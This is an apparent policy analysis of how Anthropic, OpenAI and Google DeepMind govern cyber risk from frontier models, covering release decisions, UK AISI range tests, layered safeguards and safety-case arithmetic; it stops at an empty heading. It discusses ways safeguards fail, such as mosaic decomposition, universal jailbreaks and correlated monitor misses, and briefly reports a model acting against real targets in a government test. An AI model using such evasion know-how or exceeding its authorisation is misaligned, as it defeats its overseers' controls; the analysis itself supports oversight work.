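Anthropic's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the early versions defined capability levels, matched each to a set of safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 as the stricter standard.

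Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force in late 2025, set thresholds of this kind for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research. It put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. The concern was that a model could significantly enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. This is close to OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical, but Anthropic's policy didn't automatically require any action if a model had the ability. Anthropic promised to consult experts, to test models before or after release, and to consider restricting access or releasing in phases.

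Anthropic treated cyber differently because defenders benefit from the capabilities too. It saw no clear reason to expect defences against weapons to improve enough to offset the danger, but it thought the capabilities on its watch list might not need stronger safeguards, perhaps because defenders could use the same skills. That may be right in the long run, but it is less reassuring for the first months after a big jump in capability, when attackers can use new flaws before most organisations have installed the fixes.

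The missing cyber threshold also affected what Anthropic had to prove. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a weapons threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. OpenAI applied much the same rule to GPT-5.3-Codex. Because version 2.2 had no such threshold for cyber, Anthropic never had to publish the kind of inability argument that OpenAI published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it could not breach its policy by releasing a model with dangerous cyber skills.

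Anthropic had said that a future version of its policy would settle the cyber thresholds and safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. None is for cyber, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, didn't add a cyber threshold.

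Version 3 comes closest to a cyber requirement in its entry on automated research, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its products do not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Such harm would presumably include a catastrophic cyberattack. But the recommendation applies only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It is also addressed to the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the recommendation.

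Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a blog post, saying that capability levels set in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. OpenAI's canary thresholds create the same problem, but OpenAI kept its thresholds and applied the stricter label when in doubt. Anthropic had also taken precautions when in doubt, but in version 3 it gave thresholds a smaller role and promised regular reports on the overall level of risk.

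This doesn't explain why cyber in particular was left out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of those regular reports, covers the same four categories and gives the company's criteria for choosing them. Anthropic looks for harms that are large and likely, and in which AI has a clear role. It gives lower priority to types of attack that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless there are specific reasons to think AI will change the pattern, and more weight to threats that are hard to spot early. Cyberattacks are common, but even the worst have done far less damage than a pandemic, and many smaller incidents would probably come before a catastrophic one. That may be why cyber was left out, though this is a guess from the criteria. If so, Anthropic was already close to having a specific reason to reconsider, because it made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available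 to its staff on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Until it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic had measured its models' cyber skill mainly with tests in the style of capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that these tests had largely stopped being useful for measuring it. On Cybench, a public set of challenges from past competitions, the model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic could run, in all ten trials.

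CyberGym, a harder benchmark, has 1,507 tasks drawn from real open-source projects. In each task, the model receives a general description of a known flaw and has to find and reproduce it. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The flaws were already public, so memorization may have raised both scores, as it raised Astra's on ExploitBench.

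The most informative comparison used the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had earlier found a number of flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed in the next version. But it had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this into a standard test. It gave each model 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and ran five attempts from each category, 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to work out which crashes were useful and turn one into an exploit that could copy a secret file. It received half marks for partial control and full marks for running its own code.

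Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. Almost all its successes used the same two flaws, which it repeatedly picked out from different starting points. Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, in case the model had just been lucky with two easy targets. Mythos Preview still did much better. Across the tests, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably.

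Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, unexpectedly did better in the second run, after Anthropic had removed the two best flaws. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as promising, concentrated on them and failed, whereas without them it explored more widely and found something it could exploit. This illustrates why inability is so hard to establish. The first version of the test understated what Sonnet 4.6 could do, and Anthropic discovered this only through a second run that it did for a different purpose.

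The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because Anthropic ran the browser's JavaScript engine without its sandbox, as Irregular later did when it tested Astra. Anthropic put more weight on its work with real software. With little human steering, Mythos Preview found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases built working exploits for them.

Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private cyber ranges from start to finish, but it failed on another that simulated industrial control systems. It also found no new way to escape a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. The model would surely have rated High on OpenAI's scale. It is harder to tell whether it would have rated Critical, because that depends on success against many well-defended systems, and Anthropic wasn't testing against OpenAI's definition.

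### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic wrote that these cyber capabilities were the main reason it would not make the model generally available. It was concerned that broad access to these skills could speed up attacks as well as defence. Instead, it gave a limited group of organisations that maintain important software access for defensive work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

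Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The formal assessment under that policy gave little reason to withhold it. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low in all the categories the policy covers, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

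Anthropic's policy did leave room for the decision. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic updated the policy to version 3.1 to say explicitly that it remained free to take measures such as pausing development even when the policy did not require them. It described this as a clarification of what had always been true.

Anthropic also maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. That framework defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which a large cyberattack could cause. The footnote concerns only the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it doesn't show what the Frontier Compliance Framework required.

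The fact that the choice was voluntary perhaps made little difference to the public in April 2026, because the model stayed restricted either way, but it matters more for what came next. A company that restricts a model at its own discretion can also lift the restriction at its own discretion, and outsiders have no prior standard for judging whether the time has come. On the other hand, OpenAI had a written cyber threshold, yet it made a less cautious decision that spring than the company without one. OpenAI's framework allowed the release of a High model with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI itself judged when they did.

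### From withholding to release

The news story *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a ‘Safe’ Version* (2026) quotes an early June update in which Anthropic said it would need "highly robust safeguards" against cyber misuse before general release. Anthropic added that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them.

On 9 June, days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners, but with extra safeguards. Anthropic presumably had those safeguards nearly finished when it wrote the update. Even so, the gap between "yet to develop" and a general release was remarkably short, and no published threshold defined when the safeguards were good enough.

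Anthropic made a safeguard argument for releasing Fable 5, conceding that Δ in the formula was large but claiming that p was low. Its launch post said that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". This threshold was informal, as the policy had none for cyber. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models puts Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development, and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. It concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

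Anthropic's safeguard argument for Fable 5 still includes an inability argument. When Fable 5's monitors detect cyber work, they pass the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers instead. The arrangement is therefore only as safe as Opus 4.8. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Sonnet 5, which it gave lighter safeguards than Mythos-class models on the ground that Sonnet 5 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks. Anthropic thus relied on both arguments, varying the balance by model, and drew no formal line between them.

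The pattern continued with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic described their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released, but its policy still did not account for them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, points out that offensive cyber had no chapter, formal rating or threshold, yet led to more of the report's changes than anything else. For example, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", mainly because Mythos 5 had acted against real targets during a British government test.

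Anthropic publishes separate ratings for the risk that its models act badly on their own and the risk that someone uses them to make a known biological weapon. Its August report does not rate the residual risk of cyber misuse, even though that danger led Anthropic to withhold a model for the first time. Anthropic has moved to a safeguard argument in its release decisions but has not added that argument to the policy meant to govern them.

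### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's policy because it has a cyber threshold, which Google calls a critical capability level. As of late 2025, a model reached this level if it helped attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is about Δ, so it avoids the objection to the emphasis on automation in OpenAI's definition of High. But the threshold is no easier to measure, because a developer must estimate how much harm attackers would do without the model.

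Google also set an alert threshold below each critical capability level. A model that passes the threshold has not necessarily reached the level, but Google treats passing it as a sign to prepare. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the cyber alert threshold but had not reached the critical capability level. Google was still making an inability argument, but with a smaller margin.

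Google's alert threshold resembles OpenAI's canary thresholds, but the two companies responded differently when a model reached them. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High once it had passed all the canary thresholds, whereas Google evaluated Gemini 3 Pro further after the alert and still placed it below the level. Google's approach makes better use of additional evidence, provided that the additional tests are hard and the testers elicit the model's capabilities well. It also lets a developer keep making an inability argument after the first tests have stopped supporting it.

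Google's 2025 conclusion doesn't establish whether it could still make that argument for Gemini 4. OpenAI's rating for its Codex models changed less than three months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a year-old finding of inability is poor evidence about a newer model. The case that developers changed their reasoning during 2026 rests on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The British tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

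In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest general model. Because the same institute tested both, its results allow a better comparison than the companies' system cards, which use different tasks and settings.

The AI Security Institute used two kinds of test. The first was a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography and exploitation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. At the easier apprentice level, its score of more than 85% was broadly comparable to those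 of Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

The second kind of test used two cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment.

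Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten. Neither model finished Cooling Tower. In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint finished both ranges.

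| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | no |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 | no |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – | no |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

The April results can't show which of the two models is better, because each model had only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the models were equally good, a gap as large as six successes against two would still occur by chance about one time in six. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because no model had finished that range before.

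The ranges were also easier than most real targets. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. The testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had got it inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

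Other features of the tests probably made the models look weaker than they were. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced more successes. Its failure on Cooling Tower in April was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer checkpoint had finished the range a month later, though a developer might have cited the April failure as proof that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment.

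The institute's estimates of the general trend became outdated just as quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened that to 4.7 months, and then both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster rate. The institute thinks these skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer can't preserve an inability argument simply by not training its models for hacking.

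### Why was one withheld and the other released?

On 30 April, the day the institute published its GPT-5.5 results, the software developer Willison (2026) said that the model was comparable to Mythos but, unlike Mythos, already generally available. If OpenAI and Anthropic both based their release decisions on capability alone, at least one of them made a mistake.

Anthropic could reply that it was the first to face the decision. In early April nobody outside a few laboratories could use a model like Mythos Preview, so releasing it would have given attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere. Holding it back gave defenders time to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic could add that its main evidence was the zero-days the model found in real operating systems and browsers, and that two models with equal scores on an undefended range might differ a good deal in their ability to find them.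 Above all, it believed that its safeguards were not strong enough for a public release.

OpenAI could give different reasons. It had first treated a model as High in February, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and had been building safeguards for that level. Its framework accepts such safeguards as a basis for release. The institute's ranges had no defenders, so success on them did not show that GPT-5.5 could break into hardened systems, as Critical requires. OpenAI could also argue that far more defenders need such a model than any invitation-only programme can reach. A small company or a volunteer who maintains one piece of software is unlikely to be invited.

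Attackers did not have Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had withheld it, so OpenAI's weakest reply would be that they already had an equivalent. Once GPT-5.5 was public, however, Anthropic had less reason to keep withholding Mythos Preview, because an attacker who could get what they wanted from GPT-5.5 would lose little by being refused Anthropic's model. The benefit of withholding it after April therefore depended partly on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

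The two companies seem to have disagreed about those safeguards. GPT-5.5 had been on general release for more than a month when Anthropic wrote in June that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic may have had the stronger May checkpoint in mind, or may have been applying a stricter standard than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". Otherwise its statement implied that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 too early. The disagreement was about how often an attacker would get the models' full help. The British capability tests can't resolve it, because they measured what the models could do for an attacker who already had that help.

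## How is the safeguard argument put together?

OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report before it deploys a High model. Under its framework, the report should cover the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well those safeguards work, the residual risk, and any notable limitations in that information. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

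GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that needed such a report for cyber. OpenAI keeps the full report internal, partly because some details would help attackers, but published a summary in the model's system card. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this kind of argument a control safety case.

### A threat model built on campaigns

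OpenAI began by profiling likely attackers and tracing the routes by which they could cause severe harm. On each route, it looked for gating steps, where an attacker must overcome an obstacle and a model might help. OpenAI concluded that severe harm comes from sustained campaigns, in which attackers combine several skills, often with custom tools, to spy, coerce, disrupt or steal on a large scale. A model could reduce the people, time or money such a campaign needs.

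OpenAI distinguishes these campaigns from conventional cyber abuse, such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. Its usage policies prohibit both, but the distinction narrows what the Safeguards Report has to prove. A rise in opportunistic ransomware would not by itself show that the safeguards had failed at their main task, even if the total damage was large.

Treating attacks as campaigns also affects which safeguards make sense. An attacker who needs a model's help for weeks gives the developer many chances to notice, and a single harmful answer may do little damage. But each request in a campaign can look innocent. Refusals and monitors mostly assess the current exchange, and account enforcement is the only one of OpenAI's layers designed to add up risk over time.

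### Three categories of request

OpenAI derived a taxonomy of cyber requests from the threat model and uses it to train the model, build the monitor and choose which accounts people should review.

| Category | What it covers | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly support an attack | The model helps fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by AI agents, large-scale scanning, or offensive tools aimed at hardened systems, without data theft, malware deployment or destruction | The model helps as far as it can without giving the high-risk details; trusted users get more |
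| Harmful actions | Working malware, credential theft, data theft, destruction or chained exploits on other people's systems | The model refuses or steers towards something safer, even for trusted users |

The boundary between the last two categories depends heavily on permission, which is often unclear from the text of a request. For example, a security firm may legitimately chain exploits against a client's network if the client has consented.

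OpenAI's description of the middle category isn't entirely consistent. It says in one place that the model completes dual-use requests, and in another that it withholds high-risk information. The monitor is designed to block high-risk dual use, yet logged-in users have access to High capabilities by default. This most likely means that an ordinary user could get some of this help, and had to verify their identity only after asking for it often.

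### Four layers

The first layer is the model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful actions or redirect the user, and to give safer, less detailed answers to high-risk dual-use requests.

The second is a two-tier misuse monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which classifies the content under the taxonomy and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI can also send some risky requests to a less capable model.

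The third layer, account enforcement, collects signals about each user and can lead to a warning, a restriction or a ban. The fourth, trusted access, lets people doing legitimate security work keep using the model for high-risk dual-use tasks once they have verified their identity.

These layers correspond to the three claims in OpenAI's framework from the first section. Training supports the claim about refusals, the monitor and account enforcement support the claim about catching users who get through, and identity checks support the claim about who receives access. The framework requires at least one claim to deal adequately with each plausible known route to severe harm, so a developer can accept a weak layer if another covers the same route.

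All four layers control access to an ability that the model still has, so a complete jailbreak would give an attacker a model with High cyber capability. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) also includes filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which aims to stop a model from acquiring the ability. OpenAI's framework lists filtering as an option, but the Codex summary doesn't mention it for cyber. This is understandable, because defenders need the same knowledge.

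### How OpenAI tested the layers

In 2025 OpenAI abandoned what it called the "flawed approach" of rerunning capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on. A low score might mean only that the model had refused a tester who was not trying to get around the refusal. OpenAI's framework instead calls for a measure of each safeguard's performance and a threshold it must meet.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI measured how often the model followed its cyber policy in chats and agent tasks that were not in its training data. Experts labelled difficult cases for the monitor, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Red-teamers, people hired to attack the safeguards, ran one campaign to find universal jailbreaks and another to find individual harmful exchanges that the monitor failed to block. The British AI Security Institute also attacked a version of the model with the monitor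 attached.

The summary reports no tests of account enforcement or trusted access. The framework suggests such tests, for example measuring how many accounts a red-teamer can create without detection. The summary gives a performance threshold for only one component, the fast classifier, which OpenAI set to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. Readers can't tell what results on the other tests would have stopped the release.

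### Residual risks and the conclusion

OpenAI lists six risks that remain after all this:

- The monitor raises many false alarms, and the work of reviewing them can delay the discovery of real attackers.
- A malicious user may pass the vetting for trusted access.
- An attacker may split a campaign into steps that each count as low-risk dual use. OpenAI calls this mosaic decomposition and marks it "under-studied".
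- The company that verifies identities may make a mistake, or a banned user may return under a new identity.
- Experts may disagree about how to classify a borderline request.
- Universal jailbreaks may exist that nobody has found yet.

OpenAI nevertheless concludes that the risk is "sufficiently minimized", and gives three reasons. The first is that "discovering such jailbreaks will be challenging". The second is that users who succeed "will still be subject to detection and enforcement via our monitoring systems". Third, OpenAI expects "to be able to discover and respond to publicly discovered jailbreaks", through a bug bounty (rewards for people who report weaknesses) and rapid fixes.

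In context, the risk that OpenAI calls sufficiently minimized is only the last item on the list, the discovery of new universal jailbreaks after release. For most of the others, OpenAI describes partial remedies or none, and does not explain why the remaining risk is small enough. The gap is widest for mosaic decomposition, where an attacker asks only permitted questions and doesn't need a jailbreak, so none of the three grounds applies.

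The grounds also differ in how well they address jailbreaks. Red-teamers had already found several complete universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI decided were "not blocking", partly because other safeguards were in place. These jailbreaks weaken the first ground, so the argument relies more on the second. The third helps with jailbreaks that somebody publishes or reports, but a criminal group that finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

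### What changed for Astra

Seven months later, OpenAI had to make the argument for a Critical model. In the Astra system card, OpenAI considers two ways that the model could cause serious cyber harm: a malicious user could direct it, or the model could take a harmful action that nobody had authorised. For misuse, OpenAI describes three catastrophic scenarios:

- an attacker develops a wormable exploit, one that can spread from machine to machine by itself, for a widely used system;
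- an attacker disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure;
- an attacker breaks into international financial systems and causes losses of many billions of dollars.

For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It considers both small groups and well-resourced ones. The scenarios make the argument easier to examine because a critic can ask, for example, which safeguard would stop the worm. The financial scenario starts at a figure well below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

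OpenAI's threat model now includes mosaic decomposition, in which attackers may spread permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI previously listed this as a leftover risk. It also now assumes that attackers may take over the accounts of trusted users.

The layers also changed. OpenAI trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into Astra and can switch it on for accounts that look risky, so information from account enforcement now affects what the model refuses. The misuse monitor also includes activation classifiers, first used with GPT-5.6 Sol, which detect patterns inside the model as it writes. If a pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. For users without trusted access, the monitor also restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of chained exploits.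 A separate monitor looks for unauthorised behaviour by Astra itself.

OpenAI also changed how it grades jailbreaks. A jailbreak can get past the refusals but leave the model confused or less skilled, so testers now check whether the jailbroken model can still write exploits on ExploitBench. This is a better measure of what an attacker would gain than counting forbidden answers.

OpenAI states that its leadership found the safeguards "sufficient for Astra's public launch", but it explains this conclusion less fully in public than it did for GPT-5.3-Codex, a less dangerous model. OpenAI doesn't list the residual misuse risks for Astra or give an equivalent of the three grounds it gave for GPT-5.3-Codex. The internal report may contain both.

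### A safety case that estimates harm

OpenAI's summaries don't connect the test results to an amount of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could make that connection. The developer's main claim is that, with its safeguards, the model does not raise expected large-scale harm above a chosen threshold.

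Clymer and colleagues evidently wrote their method with biological weapons in mind, though they present it as suitable for any threat. Their formulas count attempts at "PPP synthesis", where PPP probably stands for potential pandemic pathogen, and some of their evidence concerns novices who develop pathogens. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

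The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write harmful requests that represent the steps towards the harm, and red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil them, in any order and any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. The developer then plots a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got the model to fulfil after a given amount of time.

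Banning red-teamers would interrupt this test, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, earn money for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer.

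Next, an "uplift model" turns effort into expected harm. It uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts, here per year;
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt;
- f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend;
- p_none(t) and p_pre(t) are the chances that an attempt of length t succeeds with no model and with an unsafeguarded model;
- Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unsafeguarded model;
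- E(r) is the extra time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for r requests.

Only E(r) comes from the red-team test. Experts estimate the rest, using capability tests for p_pre and Q. Expected harm is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where the integral is the average chance of success over all the lengths of time that attackers spend. The safeguards enter through a second equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

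Without safeguards, an attacker would make r requests in time r/Q. With them, the attacker needs E(r) longer to reach the same chance of success. The harm added by the safeguarded model is R calculated with p_post minus R calculated with p_none. (The paper prints p_pre in the formula for the no-model case, which must be a mistake, because the model's absence would then make no difference.)

Here safeguards slow attackers down, and some run out of patience before they succeed. In the simpler formula from the first section, safeguards instead lowered the chance that an attacker got help.

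The calculation needs six assumptions. It assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, that the number of attempts per year is fixed and the attempts are spread evenly, and that each attempt is independent of the others. It also assumes that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The last two assumptions are that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that they aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false, but think that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

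Several of the assumptions fit cyberattacks badly. Astra took 12 hours, far less than two weeks, to gain full control of a hardened operating system. Attempts are not independent if attackers share an exploit, and an attacker can run many AI agents at once. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and leave fast-moving threats to later work.

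After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses and can use jailbreaks from social media or black markets, as a real attacker would. If risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all protection. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. A one-month response was therefore fast enough, but it might be too slow for an attack that takes days.

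### A cyber example

Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year to shut down regional power companies, and each success does $50 million of damage. Half the attackers give up after four weeks and half after twelve. Without a model, the four-week attempts never succeed and the twelve-week attempts succeed 1% of the time. With an unsafeguarded model, attackers make ten requests a week, and each week of work raises their chance of success by 2.5 percentage points.

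Suppose red-teamers need three extra weeks to get their first ten requests past the safeguards. They might have to find a new trick for each request, taking 0.3 weeks each time, or they might spend all three weeks finding one universal jailbreak that then works on every request.

| Case | Success after 4 weeks | Success after 12 weeks | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
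| No model | 0% | 1% | $50 million | – |
| No safeguards | 10% | 30% | $2 billion | $1.95 billion |
| New trick for every request | 2.5% | 7.5% | $500 million | $450 million |
| One universal jailbreak | 2.5% | 22.5% | $1.25 billion | $1.2 billion |

If every request needs a new jailbreak, an attacker who spends twelve weeks gets 30 requests answered, which would take three weeks without safeguards. With the universal jailbreak, the same attacker gets 90 answered in twelve weeks. If the developer's threshold is $500 million of added harm, the model passes in the first case and fails by a wide margin in the second. A red team that stopped after ten requests would have recorded the same effort in both cases.

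The last row also assumes that every attacker has to find the jailbreak alone. If somebody publishes it, the others no longer need the three weeks, and the model adds harm at close to the unsafeguarded rate. In the $450 million case, one month at that rate would add about $125 million and push the year's total over the threshold. The delay Clymer and colleagues found in their simulation would reduce the added harm, but only if attackers needed time to exploit the jailbreak.

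All these figures depend on guesses about how many people would attack and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model's main benefit is that critics can see which guess matters and dispute it.

### When do layers multiply protection?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's approach as "defense in depth". An attacker who gets past one safeguard should meet another. The second safeguard adds more protection if it fails on different requests from the first.

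Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% (10% of 10%) if their failures are independent. If they miss exactly the same requests, 10% still get through and the second layer adds nothing. The combined miss rate depends on how often the second layer misses requests that the first has already missed, which a test of the second layer on its own doesn't measure.

A mixed case is probably more realistic. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 harmful requests use a disguise that fools both layers, and that each layer independently misses 20 of the other 920. Each layer then misses 100 requests, or 10%. About 80 requests get past both layers, compared with 10 if all the misses were independent.

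OpenAI's layers of cyber safeguards could fail together for several reasons. They share a taxonomy, so a campaign split into low-risk steps may pass all of them. The model and the monitor's reasoning tier both interpret the conversation's text, so a convincing story about an authorised security test might get past both. Account enforcement relies heavily on the monitor's alarms, so a jailbreak that gets past the monitor may also keep the account from being noticed. That undercuts OpenAI's second ground for GPT-5.3-Codex, that jailbreakers would still face detection.

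For biology, OpenAI trained Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", but it does not report doing the same for cyber. The activation classifiers may help, since a disguise that fools a reader of the text might not change the patterns inside the model. But they only trigger a further check, which can still be wrong.

A harmful request escapes the two-tier monitor if either tier misses it, because the reasoning model reviews only what the fast classifier passes on. If each tier catches 90% of the harmful requests that reach it, the pair catches 81%, fewer than either would catch alone. The arrangement saves computing power but gives up some safety. For Astra, OpenAI uses more than one kind of classifier in the first tier, and any of them can pass a conversation on, which should reduce the number of harmful requests missed.

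A developer can test the layers together instead of guessing whether they are independent. OpenAI's red-teamers attacked the model and monitor as one system for both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, and Clymer and colleagues recommend testing everything except bans together. Even a good result covers only a limited number of attempts, and attackers can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the developer bans the account first.

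## How well do refusals and automated monitors withstand attack?

Davies, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that by the end of 2025 the institute had jailbroken every AI system whose safeguards it had tested. But for some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, an increase Davies credited to engineering effort. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

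### Refusal training

In refusal training, a developer gives the model many requests, some harmful and some that merely look harmful. The developer scores the responses against a written policy and adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because an agent can do damage through its actions as well as its answers. For Astra, OpenAI also strengthened the training against jailbreaks, using attacks written by other AI models.

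A model's compliance with its policy on ordinary requests is poor evidence of how it will behave when someone tries to get around that policy. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 complied with the cyber policy on 92.8% of difficult requests drawn from real traffic and 97.5% of synthetic ones. But it refused only 57% of the adversarial cyber prompts that OpenAI later used to test Astra. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because OpenAI had designed those prompts to beat its earlier models.

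### Monitors and activation classifiers

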